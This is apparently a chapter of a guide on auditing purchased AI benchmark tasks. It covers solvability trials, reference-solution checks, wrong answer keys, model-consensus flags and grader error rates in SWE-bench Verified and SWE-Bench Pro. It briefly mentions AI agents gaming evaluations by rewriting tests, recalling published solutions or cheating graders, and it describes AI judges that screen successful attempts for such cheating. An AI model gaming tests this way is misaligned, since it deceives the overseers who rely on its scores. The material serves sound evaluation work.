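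A buyer should therefore investigate a failed trial before rejecting the task. If testers fail half of the sound tasks, rejecting each task after one failure would discard half of the sound ones. At that rate, three independent testers would all fail one sound task in eight. Reading the log and review form is usually a faster way to find out whether the tester lacked skill or the task lacked information than running a second trial.

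### Two shorter versions

METR accepts less than a full trial in two cases. The first is a task that somebody has already validated, such as a homework assignment that the author once completed. The author documents where the task came from, what skill it needs and how long it took. Someone then starts the task in its container, checks that the files and software work, and submits several solutions to confirm that each gets the expected score. Ideally, these include a wrong solution, a partly correct one and the best available.

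Checking the task with solutions the author already has tests the technical conversion, but not whether someone new to the task would understand the instructions. A student who did the original homework had also been to the lectures, and may have learned there which method the teacher expected. The new instructions could leave that out, and this check wouldn't reveal the omission.

When a task takes too long to test in full, the tester reads the instructions, explores the files and tools, notes anything confusing or missing, and briefly describes how to approach the problem. The tester also estimates how long the whole task would take. The task's author can speed up the test by giving hints or partial solutions, and the written record includes any help given.

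If the tester skips parts of the task, an error in the last third can go unnoticed, and so can a time limit that is too short. Hints can also hide gaps in the task. If the author of the refund task says "and remember the commission", the tester will finish without trouble and the rule will stay missing from the task. For every recorded hint, the buyer should find where in the task a solver could have learned the same thing.

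### Running the reference solution

A buyer can run the reference solution on every task the day it arrives, at almost no cost. A script starts the environment from a clean copy, runs the reference solution and then runs the grader, which should pass it. A second script submits no work, which should fail. Reflection requires both results five times out of five, to catch graders that judge the same work inconsistently. The clean copy matters because files left over from the author's work can hide that the delivered package is incomplete. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work together, reports that the reference solutions passed on all 48 tasks and that the untouched starting state passed on none.

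The check finds missing packages, wrong file paths and limits that are too tight, but it misses any requirement that only the author knew, as in the refund task. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), another test of agents, therefore treats agreement between a grader and its reference solution as evidence of internal consistency, and adds a separately written scorer.

Reading the reference solution can reveal more than running it. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on the building of Terminal-Bench, recommends checking the solution for facts that a solver could not have known. If the task is to diagnose a fault, the solution should first run commands to find out what is wrong. A solution that goes straight to the repair may depend on the author's private knowledge. The same is true of a solution to an encryption task if the solution already contains the key. In the refund task, a reader would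 see the lines that cancel the commission and ask what in the ticket or the code shows that they are needed.

Test makers sometimes conclude too much from this check. *AgentRewind* (2026) has 82 tasks, at most three of which every agent failed. It describes the unsolved tasks as difficult rather than unsolvable because their reference solutions meet every criterion. That may well be true of those tasks, but the same reasoning would also label the refund task solvable.

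A task can also be solvable even if its reference solution fails. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) tested this on 16 tasks, such as making a payment or booking a meeting, that were small enough for a computer to search every possible course of action. Each had a main route and an approved backup. The researchers made six versions of each task, 96 in all, and 64 of these were still valid. Replaying the reference solution succeeded on only 32 of the 64. In the other 32, the researchers had disabled or renamed the main route, which broke the reference solution, but a solver could still have used the backup.

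The buyer should repeat the check before each new use of the test, because outside changes can break a task. Buchanan and colleagues found that cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had broken this way, so they relied on rerunning the reference solution.

### When every AI attempt fails

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails *k* times in a row is

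(1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance of success per attempt | 5 failures in a row | 8 failures | 20 failures | 60 failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | 92% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 77% | 66% | 36% | 5% |
| 10% | 59% | 43% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 33% | 17% | 1% | Almost 0% |

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives eight attempts as typical for its current tasks. A model that solves a task one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time.

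*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows the effect with a small coding model, which failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions of the agent then made eight runs on each of the 83 and solved seven of the tasks at least once. The paper does not attribute these successes to the modifications, since more runs of the original agent could have produced the same few.

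To be 95% confident that a model's success rate is below *p*, a buyer needs about 3/*p* failures in a row, or 60 for a rate of 5% and 300 for a rate of 1%. The cost of these attempts varies widely. The records that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues studied work out to about $4 per agent attempt, so 60 attempts would cost about $250. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used an average of $664 on each task it failed and $101 on each it solved. Sixty failures at $664 each would cost about $40,000 for a single task.

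Even 60 failed attempts show only that the model rarely solves a task, not that the task is impossible. Suppose a buyer receives 10 impossible tasks and 90 sound ones, and the model has a 5% chance of solving each sound task on any attempt. After eight attempts at each task, about 60 sound tasks and all 10 impossible ones are still unsolved, so 14% of the unsolved tasks are impossible. After 60 attempts, only about 4 sound tasks are still unsolved, and the share rises to 71%. But if the model's chance on each sound task is only 0.1%, about 85 of them are still unsolved after 60 attempts, and the buyer has learned almost nothing about which tasks are impossible. A test meant to stay difficult for future models will contain many sound tasks that current models almost never solve.

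Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so adding more models helps less than it seems. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results.

The buyer has to examine the failed attempts. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues did this for 125 tasks that no agent had honestly passed, and sorted the tasks by the first problem they found.

| What the records showed | Tasks | What to do with them |
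| --- | --- | --- |
| The reference solution failed | 14 | Repair and test again |
| Technical failures caused at least half of the failed attempts | 8 | Fix the environment first |
| A solver could pass only by cheating the grader | 4 | Redesign or drop |
| No such problem, and the reference solution passed every recorded run | 78 | Keep as possibly hard |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 | Leave undecided |

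The researchers caution that the 78 are only candidates. For 53 of them, the records contain a single run of the reference solution. The refund task would have been in this group too.

Bercovich suggests running attempts in batches of five and looking for what the failures have in common. If the agents keep giving the same wrong answer, or fail on something other than what the author said would be hard, the task needs a closer look. A buyer who suspects a missing fact can add it to the instructions and run the batch again. If adding one sentence about commissions turns five failures into five passes, the agents were failing because they lacked that fact. Similarly, during the revision of SWE-Bench Pro, five systems all solved a previously unsolved task once the instructions stated a missing rule.

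Failed attempts can't settle whether a task is solvable, however many there are, but a successful one can. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that each of its 642 tasks was solved by at least one leading model, and takes this as independent confirmation that all of them are solvable. But the success has to be legitimate, with every step based on something the task provides. An agent that rewrites the tests, remembers the published solution or happens to cancel commissions out of habit has not shown that the task is fair. Reflection therefore has an AI judge examine successful attempts for cheating, and for problems such as missing tools that the agent had to work around.

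Reflection also discards any task that a strong model fails a set number of times, though it acknowledges that these failures don't prove the task is impossible. The rule makes sense for training, because a model learns little from a task it doesn't solve. A buyer who applied the rule to a test would discard the tasks most useful for measuring the next model.

### Tasks that take days or weeks

Human trials are affordable for short tasks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests agents on collecting information from the web and organising it into documents, estimates that each task takes a person three hours. At $15 an hour, having one person attempt each task would cost $45 per task, or $4,950 for all 110, before platform fees. The team did not run a controlled human comparison.

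Experts cost more and take longer. METR's professionals spent 2,529 hours, nearly all on the 558 longer attempts. That comes to about four and a half hours per attempt and almost nine per success. At an assumed $100 an hour, each success would cost nearly $900. Vendors usually charge $200 to $2,000 for a task, so a trial can cost as much as the task.

The author's own time estimate is a poor basis for the budget. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's maintainers to solve some real problems from METR's own software. One problem took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on it and produced a solution that still needed changes.

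For the longest tasks, a full trial costs several times the price of the task. In *CaP-X* (2026), a test of writing code to control robots, seven of its own authors wrote solutions by hand. Writing solutions for lifting or stacking a cube took them less than a day. For inserting a peg or passing an object between two arms, it took two to three weeks per task. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, one such solution would cost $8,000 to $12,000. Since the solvers had helped to create the test, their success doesn't show that an outsider could solve the tasks from the instructions alone.

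For 21 of the 169 tasks in METR's 2025 study, the time a person would need was only a researcher's estimate. METR still uses expert estimates or times from quality assurance runs where it lacks reliable human times.

A buyer who can't afford full trials can use METR's shorter version for long tasks and split the remaining work among testers. One tester could start from the beginning and another from a saved version halfway through, so that someone has at least tried each part without the author's help. Each later starting point needs its own check, because the saved files may contain a decision that the first half gave no basis for.

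Another check is to ask the author for a complete path from the instructions to the accepted answer, with each step as detailed as the field normally expects. Bercovich considers this a deeper test of solvability than a passing script, and argues that an author who can't provide it probably doesn't understand the task. Writing the path takes the author some hours, but a second expert can follow it much faster than they could solve the task. If the two disagree about whether a step is common knowledge in the field, Bercovich requires the author to cite an authoritative source. The engineer from the hotel business would have to find one for the commission rule or add the rule to the ticket.

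## Is the answer key right?

A solver who has everything a task requires will still lose the mark if the recorded answer is wrong. Many tasks have a single recorded answer, such as a number, a name or the letter of an option. A buyer can check that answer by having someone else solve the task.

### How keys go wrong

Some answer keys are wrong. One MMLU question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects American net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). The keyed answer is that both fall. But the purchase adds as much to spending as it subtracts from net exports, so GDP stays the same. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave the question to 12 AI models, and all 12 answered that only net exports would fall, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

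Other keys give one of several answers that an expert could defend. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of AI models on medical questions, audited 612 keys, most of them for questions the models had missed or disagreed about. An AI auditor judged each key, and a second reviewer tried to defend every key the auditor objected to. The objections to 125 keys held up. Of those keys, only 22 were plainly wrong, while 37 were no more defensible than another option, 63 belonged to ambiguous or flawed questions, and 3 were out of date.

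Answer keys about law, prices or medical guidelines go out of date, and many are correct in only one country. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with fixed answers. Some of the hardest depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that the models' training data didn't cover, so the key was more current than the models. If the court changes its position, the key will be out of date and newer models' correct answers will be marked wrong, but the score sheet will still show them as model errors. Such questions should state the country and date they refer to.

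The key's answer can also be right but in a unit or form the question never asked for. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) describes a chemistry question from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, whose key is 11.44 kilojoules per gram. Four AI models all answered 1,900 kilojoules per mole, which is the same quantity in the unit textbooks normally use. Unless the question asks for a value per gram, the models' answer should count as correct. Short keys cause similar trouble when a program grades by comparing text. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that, on a set of factual questions called NQ-open, matching against the key rejected 37–39% of the answers that an audit counted as right.

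Finally, someone can copy a correct answer into the wrong place. *Are We Done with MMLU?* mentions questions whose answer is B in the original source but C in MMLU. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, took more than 250,000 questions from Taiwan's national examinations, which publish their answers in grids. Reading a grid one cell out gives every question the answer to the question next to it. The overall statistics did not reveal this error, and the team caught it only by checking individual questions against their knowledge of the subject.

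Many of these exam questions recur from year to year, which gave Huang and colleagues another way to check for copying errors. The official keys agreed in all but 27 of 31,312 groups of repeated questions, and only two of the 27 were real conflicts. A buyer should compare the text of the answers rather than the letters, because the options often change order. On another Taiwanese test, comparing letters produced 321 false conflicts and one real one. But this check can't catch a mistake that the examiners made every time.

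The repair depends on the fault. Rewording the question or accepting a second answer will usually fix a debatable key, while one copying error is a reason to check every task from the same file. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review CMT-Benchmark, a 50-question test of condensed matter theory. The physicists treated a missing assumption as a fault only if the intended answer depended on it and a reader could not infer it from the question. Even so, they repaired 29 questions and dropped one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61% on the original test and 87% on the revised one, with the same grader.

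### Solving the task without the key

The most dependable check is *blind re-solving*, in which a second expert does the task without seeing the answer key, the reference solution or the author's notes. The expert returns an answer and lists any assumptions they made. If the answer matches the key, the buyer accepts the key. If it doesn't, a third expert solves the task and then compares the two earlier answers without knowing which one is the key. The third expert may decide that one is right, that both are, or that the question doesn't determine which is right.

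METR's trial run can double as this check, since the tester also works without the solution. The buyer only has to compare the tester's answer with the key.

The third expert will have many tasks to review. Suppose 10 of 100 keys are wrong and the second expert solves 85% of tasks correctly. The second expert will disagree with 13 or 14 of the 90 correct keys and with nearly all of the 10 wrong ones. So about 24 tasks go to the third expert, and more than half of them have a correct key. A buyer who rewrote the key after every disagreement would introduce more errors than the original 10.

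How much a match proves depends on the form of the answer. If two people separately arrive at the same eight-digit number, it is almost certainly right, but if they both misread a question with four options, they can easily choose the same wrong one.

Showing reviewers the key and asking whether it is right takes less work, but they tend to approve it. They look for a route to the recorded answer and stop when they find a plausible one, as FrontierMath's second reviewers probably did. They are especially likely to miss ambiguity, because the key shows them how the author meant the question.

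Experiments on related tasks have had similar results. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which seeing wrong suggestions from an AI model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. These doctors had been trained to use AI and could choose whether to consult it.

AI models influence each other too. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), models answered 11,094 medical questions separately and then again after consultation. With Qwen3-32B, unanimous answers rose from 68% to 94% of questions, but unanimous wrong answers also rose, from 15% to 27%. Huang and colleagues found that two of the three AI judges on one of their review panels approved 92–99% of what they saw, so the panel effectively had one judge.

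None of these experiments involved experts checking answer keys, so the size of the effect in that setting is uncertain. A buyer can measure it by planting some wrong keys and counting how many the reviewers report. For a later check, Huang and colleagues chose a judge that had caught every wrong key they planted.

If a full blind solution takes too much work, the reviewer can at least commit to an answer before opening the key. The auditor in *From Small to Large* chose its own answer before rating the key, but this was a weaker check because the key was visible the whole time.

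Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers for CritPt, a test of research-level physics. Their physicists derived answers to 56 of the 70 problems. On the original wording of these problems, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the physicists in 83% of its attempts, although the testing company Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32% on all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in how the two groups evaluated the answers. That is plausible, since they found bad graders on other physics tests, but without the official answers they could not rule out errors in the key. A buyer who owns the key can check it against independently derived answers.

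### Using agreement between models

AI models can make a cheap first pass over a whole delivery. In a *model-consensus check*, several strong models answer each question independently, without seeing the answer key. An expert then examines the questions on which the models agree with each other but not with the key.

Yue and Vance tried this on 5,406 MMLU questions with four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions all 12 models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. Experts found the key wrong in 63 of these cases and left the other 6 unresolved. The earlier review of MMLU found faults of some kind in 6.5% of questions, so an expert who read 69 questions at random would have found only four or five faulty ones.

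However, the check missed more wrong keys than it caught. The earlier review had corrected 85 of the keys in the comparison, and all 12 models' answers differed from the original key in only 34 of those cases, so the check would have missed the other 51 (60%). If it catches 40% of wrong keys in general, the 63 confirmed errors suggest that about 158 of the 5,406 keys are wrong. One reason for the misses is that requiring all 12 models to disagree with the key is strict. Some models may also have learned MMLU's wrong answers during training, since it has been public for years. This problem should be smaller for new, private tasks.

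A looser rule catches more wrong keys but raises more false alarms. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 73 multiple-choice statistics questions to 15 models and reviewed every question that at most one model got right. They found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. One listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other reviewed questions were difficult, relied on an image, or needed a result from an earlier question that the models hadn't seen.

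*From Small to Large* gives figures for a rule between these two. On 94 questions that all 12 of its models got wrong according to the key, at least eight models gave the same answer. The objection to the key was upheld in 59 of these cases (63%). But a model judged these keys in the first place, and it may have shared some of the other models' mistakes.

### When models share a mistake

The check is fallible because models don't make mistakes independently. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to MMStar, a test of questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% by chance. The models were unanimous against the key on 134 of the 1,500 questions, which the paper calls only candidates for correction.

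Liu gives a formula for the probability that a whole panel makes the same mistake. Let *a* be the models' average accuracy, *ρ* the correlation between two models' errors, and *s* the probability that a model gives the most popular wrong answer when it is wrong. With *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1, the probability that all *M* models give that same wrong answer is

*s*^*M* × the product of ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*) for *j* = 0, 1, …, *M* − 1

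The product is the probability that every model is wrong, and *s*^*M* is the probability that they are then wrong in the same way. If four models are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong on 0.16% of questions. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different companies. At that correlation, all four are wrong on 6.4% of questions, or 40 times as many.

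The table applies the formula to an invented delivery of 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. It assumes four models, a correlation of 0.47 and an *s* of 0.7. The probability that all four models are right comes from the same formula, with *a* in place of 1 − *a* in the product. The table leaves out the few wrong keys on which the models share some other wrong answer.

| Average accuracy of the models | Wrong keys flagged, out of 50 | Correct keys flagged, out of 950 | Share of flags that are justified |
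| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 45 | 3 | 94% |
| 80% | 31 | 15 | 68% |
| 50% | 13 | 59 | 18% |

So a unanimous vote is stronger evidence of a wrong key on an easy test than on a hard one. Current models do very well on MMLU, and nearly all of Yue and Vance's flags were justified. A buyer who commissions a test because models do badly at the subject is closer to the bottom row, where most flags come from the models' own mistakes. The share of justified flags also falls as the keys improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 keys were wrong, it would drop from 68% to 29% in the middle row.

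Wang, Wang and Yang found a similar pattern in medicine. On three tests, 13%, 18% and 22% of unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. On MedXpertQA, a harder test on which their system did little better than guessing, the figure was 79%. These numbers probably overstate how often a unanimous panel of strong models would be wrong, because all eight votes came from one small model, Qwen3-8B. Liu measured an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from the same model, compared with 0.47 between models from different companies, so eight runs of one model are a poor substitute for a panel.

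Liu's own panel had four models from different companies, and the key marked it unanimously wrong on 6 of GPQA's 198 questions. That sounds rare, but the panel was unanimous on only about 26 questions, so the key rejected nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers. Liu then read all six:

- Two were grading mistakes. In one, the key was "1, 2, 4" and the grader rejected "1, 2, and 4".
- One was the chemistry question with the answer in kilojoules per gram.
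- In another chemistry question, all four models left out details of the molecule's three-dimensional structure that the key required.
- In a physics question, the models linked an absorption line to hydrogen's well-known 21-centimetre line, while the key named the cold gas between the stars.
- In the last, the models counted 2,500 revolutions of a particle in an accelerator and the key had 3,536.

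The last two numbers differ by a factor of the square root of two, which suggests that the models and the question's author made different assumptions about the accelerator. Liu counts this as a shared error by the models. A physicist would have to read the question to determine whether it rules out the models' assumption. The number of models that made the assumption is irrelevant to that judgment.

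Models can also agree because they all received the same incomplete material. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models search company filings for certain loan conditions. When all four found none in a filing, they were wrong about one time in twenty. Gun traced all 16 misses in a sample to rules the models shared, such as which parts of the filing to read. Similarly, if a question is missing its figure, a panel of models may confidently agree on an answer that the figure would have ruled out.

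### A flag, but not a new key

Agreement between models is a good reason to pay an expert to review the key, but not to change it. Even when the key is wrong, the models' answer may be wrong too. According to EconoTimes, this happened in two of Yue and Vance's 63 cases. One question had no fully correct option, and the experts chose a third answer for the other. In *From Small to Large*, the reviewer chose the models' answer in only 45 of the 59 cases in which the objection survived.

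Keys written by models also vary with the model. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B rebuilt the lists of acceptable answers for about 300 English and 300 Chinese questions. Its lists were identical to the originals for 61% of the English questions and 29% of the Chinese ones. The new English lists helped Llama models the most, probably because these models phrase things in similar ways.

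A test with consensus keys would also penalise progress. If today's models share a misconception, the key would record it as the truth, and the first system to answer correctly would lose the mark. The expert should therefore change a key only for a reason that another expert can check, such as a derivation, a calculation or a published source. Models can help find such a reason. Wang, Wang and Yang had their system search for evidence against its own unanimous answers and then answer again. Wrong answers changed in 14–27% of cases and correct ones in only 3–6%, so the expert should be suspicious of an answer that changes, but most wrong answers stayed the same.

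A single model can expose a wrong answer key if experts can verify its work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, ended with 49 of 50 correct. Many contributors had written their problems by changing parameters in their own published calculations, so even people who know a calculation well can get a new version of it wrong.

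Rechecking only the answers marked wrong misses any incorrect key that the model's answer matches. A chance match is unlikely in TheoPhysEval because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. But some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, and a key that came partly from a model can contain the same mistake as the answer it is used to mark. Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that didn't specify a convention, and they extended the key to accept the conventions that had appeared in their runs. A later system that makes another reasonable choice could still be marked wrong.

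A buyer should therefore also send the expert a random sample of tasks on which the models and the key agree. The expert may find very few faults in these. The AI auditor in *From Small to Large* checked the keys to 60 questions that all 12 models had answered correctly and objected to none. Even if the auditor missed nothing, a sample of 60 can't rule out a fault rate of almost 5% among such questions.

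## Does the grader accept correct work and reject incorrect work?

A score can be wrong even when the answer key is correct, because the grader still has to recognise a correct response. Many tasks have no single answer to record. Two engineers could write quite different code for the refund ticket and both be right, so the grader has to run the code and check what it does.

Most graders use one of five methods, and all five can make mistakes in both directions.

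| Grader | What it does | How correct work can fail | How incorrect work can pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer matching | Compares the response with the key | The response puts the same answer in another form | The response lists several answers, one of them right |
| Software tests | Run the submitted code and check the results | A test requires a detail that the instructions leave open | No test covers the part that is wrong |
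| End-state check | Compares the files or database an agent leaves behind with the expected state | The grader knows only one of several acceptable end states | The expected state is the one the agent started with |
| Rubric | Awards marks for a list of criteria | A criterion describes the author's approach, and others would do | The list leaves out something essential |
| AI judge | A model reads the response and decides | The judge doesn't recognise an equivalent answer | The judge overlooks an error |

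### What grading errors do to a score

Let *p* be the share of tasks that a system truly solves. Let *b* be the false-fail rate, the share of correct work that the grader rejects, and *a* the false-pass rate, the share of incorrect work that it accepts. The observed pass rate is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

The first term is the correct work that gets through, and the second is the incorrect work that gets through. If a system truly solves 60% of the tasks, *b* is 20% and *a* is 5%, the score is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.48 + 0.02, or 50%. With 100 tasks, the results look like this:

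| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct work | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Incorrect work | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

With these error rates, a perfect system scores 80% and a system that solves nothing scores 5%. The errors cancel out only for a system that solves *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the tasks, here 20%. The grader overstates the scores of weaker systems and understates those of stronger ones. The measured gap between two systems is 1 − *a* − *b* times the real gap, here three-quarters of it.

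Published audits rarely report *a* or *b* directly. In the table, an auditor who reads only the passes will find that 2 of 50 (4%) are wrong, and one who reads only the failures will find that 12 of 50 (24%) are correct. The buyer needs a sample of both passes and failures to calculate *a* and *b*, because each rate depends on both.

The formula also assumes that the grader treats all systems alike. A test that requires a particular function name favours systems that happen to choose that name, so *b* can differ between systems and the ranking can change.

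### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

The best-documented grading errors are in SWE-bench, which turns past repairs to open-source software into tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and passes after the developer's repair. The other passes both before and after the developer's repair, and is used to check that a repair breaks nothing else. The AI system is given the bug report and the code but not the tests, and its repair must pass both sets.

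The project's developers wrote these tests to confirm their own repair. They had no reason to make the tests accept every other working repair, and the tests in the original SWE-bench often rejected some that worked. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to remove the bad tasks. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines the 138 problems described earlier, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found faults in 59.4%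 of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the developer's own solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description never asked for, and 5.1% had other faults.

One of the tasks with overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's program diagrams take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original developer created but which isn't mentioned in the task description, so a solution without a function of that name fails before the tests check what it does. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the developer had fixed three faults at once. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

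OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, where it had evidence that models had memorised some of the solutions, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks from the new set, done with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The most common problem was weak tests. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one, so they didn't check this. Another task's tests were copied from a version of the software in which "is not one of" worked like "is one of". The tests required that mistake, so a correct solution would fail.

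OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the 286 in two ways:

- AI agents examined each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run the tests. A researcher read their reports and made the final decision, which confirmed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731).
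- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and formed their own view before they saw the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

OpenAI put the share of faulty tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it. It sorted most of the faults into four types. *Overly strict tests* enforce details that the prompt leaves open. *Underspecified prompts* omit requirements that the tests enforce and that a solver could not reasonably infer. *Low-coverage tests* check so little that incomplete work passes. *Misleading prompts* point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in a task from the Open Library project, the description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two, so a system that followed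 the instructions would fail.

The other 445 tasks went through only the automated filter, so the audit doesn't show how many are broken. A deeper review of even 50 of them, picked at random, would have given some idea. Weak tests are again the most likely fault to have slipped through, because they produce passes. The two reviews also differed most on this type of fault. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

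Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task. Other users of the two tests therefore can't remove the tasks OpenAI found broken or check whether they agree with its verdicts. A buyer who pays for an audit of delivered tasks should ask for the verdict on every task and the reason for it.

### What strict tests cost

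A test that is too strict may have rejected many correct solutions or few. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to measure how many by loosening tests and regrading old solutions. They first had two AI models read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct repair would pass. For 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%), both models judged that some reasonable correct repairs would fail.

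In one flagged task, a date field crashes when someone enters a huge year. The task description requires only that the field stop crashing, but the test requires it to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the numbers the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. The flagged tasks could simply be harder, so this gap alone doesn't show that the tests were unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen only the disputed requirements. The new tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the reference solution and the solutions that had passed before. Of 2,186 solutions that had failed only the tests for the repair, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

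Some solutions that pass only after a test is loosened will be bad. To measure the effect of loosening alone, Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. The researchers read a few solutions for each task, and in four of the five, those solutions fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their score correction as an upper limit. It would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 submissions, or up to 12 percentage points.

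A test can reasonably keep its exact inputs secret, but *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, rules out secret requirements. If the instructions ask for JSON and CSV support, the grader may use any valid JSON file, including one the solver has never seen, but it may not also require YAML support. Similarly, an instruction to write an error log does not justify a test that accepts only one exact message.

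The way authors write a task affects how often they break this rule. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) looked for tests that depend on names, file paths or exact values missing from the task description. On SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of larger programming jobs, parts of a job with such a hidden name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Across four other benchmarks, the problem affected a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions were release notes or AI-written summaries, but almost none when the makers had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests. Buyers of new tasks should see this problem less often, because the instructions and tests can be written together. A vendor that converts old repairs into tasks will need to do much more checking.

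### Tests that let bad work through

SWE-bench Verified can also accept incorrect solutions. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developer changed. A solution can therefore break something that other test files cover and still pass.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for half of the 500 tasks. They had a model write subtly wrong solutions that passed the existing tests, then added tests to reject them. One task requires converting a database password to text. The old test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 submitted solutions passed without converting other kinds. Across 30 leading systems, 11,041 solutions had passed the old tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth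 place.

The rejected solutions are 20% of the passes, but the false-pass rate *a* is the share of incorrect solutions that passed. The 30 systems made 15,000 attempts at the 500 tasks, and 3,959 of those attempts failed the old tests. If every rejection under the new tests was right, and the old tests had rejected no correct work, then 6,143 solutions were incorrect and the old tests had passed 36% of them. The old tests did reject some correct work, so fewer of the failures were incorrect, which would raise the rate. Some of the new tests may be too strict, which would lower it.

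The false passes and false fails in SWE-bench Verified partly cancel out. The stronger tests lowered scores by 14.6 points on average, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise a typical top submission by about 9 points. These figures can't simply be added, because a solution that passes the loosened tests might fail the strengthened ones. Still, a plausible total score is poor evidence that the grader works, because errors in opposite directions can offset each other. Both corrections also changed nearly every system's ranking.

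Sometimes the instructions state a requirement that the tests don't check. In *SWE-Gate*, Li (2026) built 303 repair tasks that include conditions taken from real code reviews, with separate tests for the repair and for the conditions. Of 644 solutions that passed the repair tests, 221 (34%) broke a condition the system had been given. A grader with only the repair tests would have accepted all 644.

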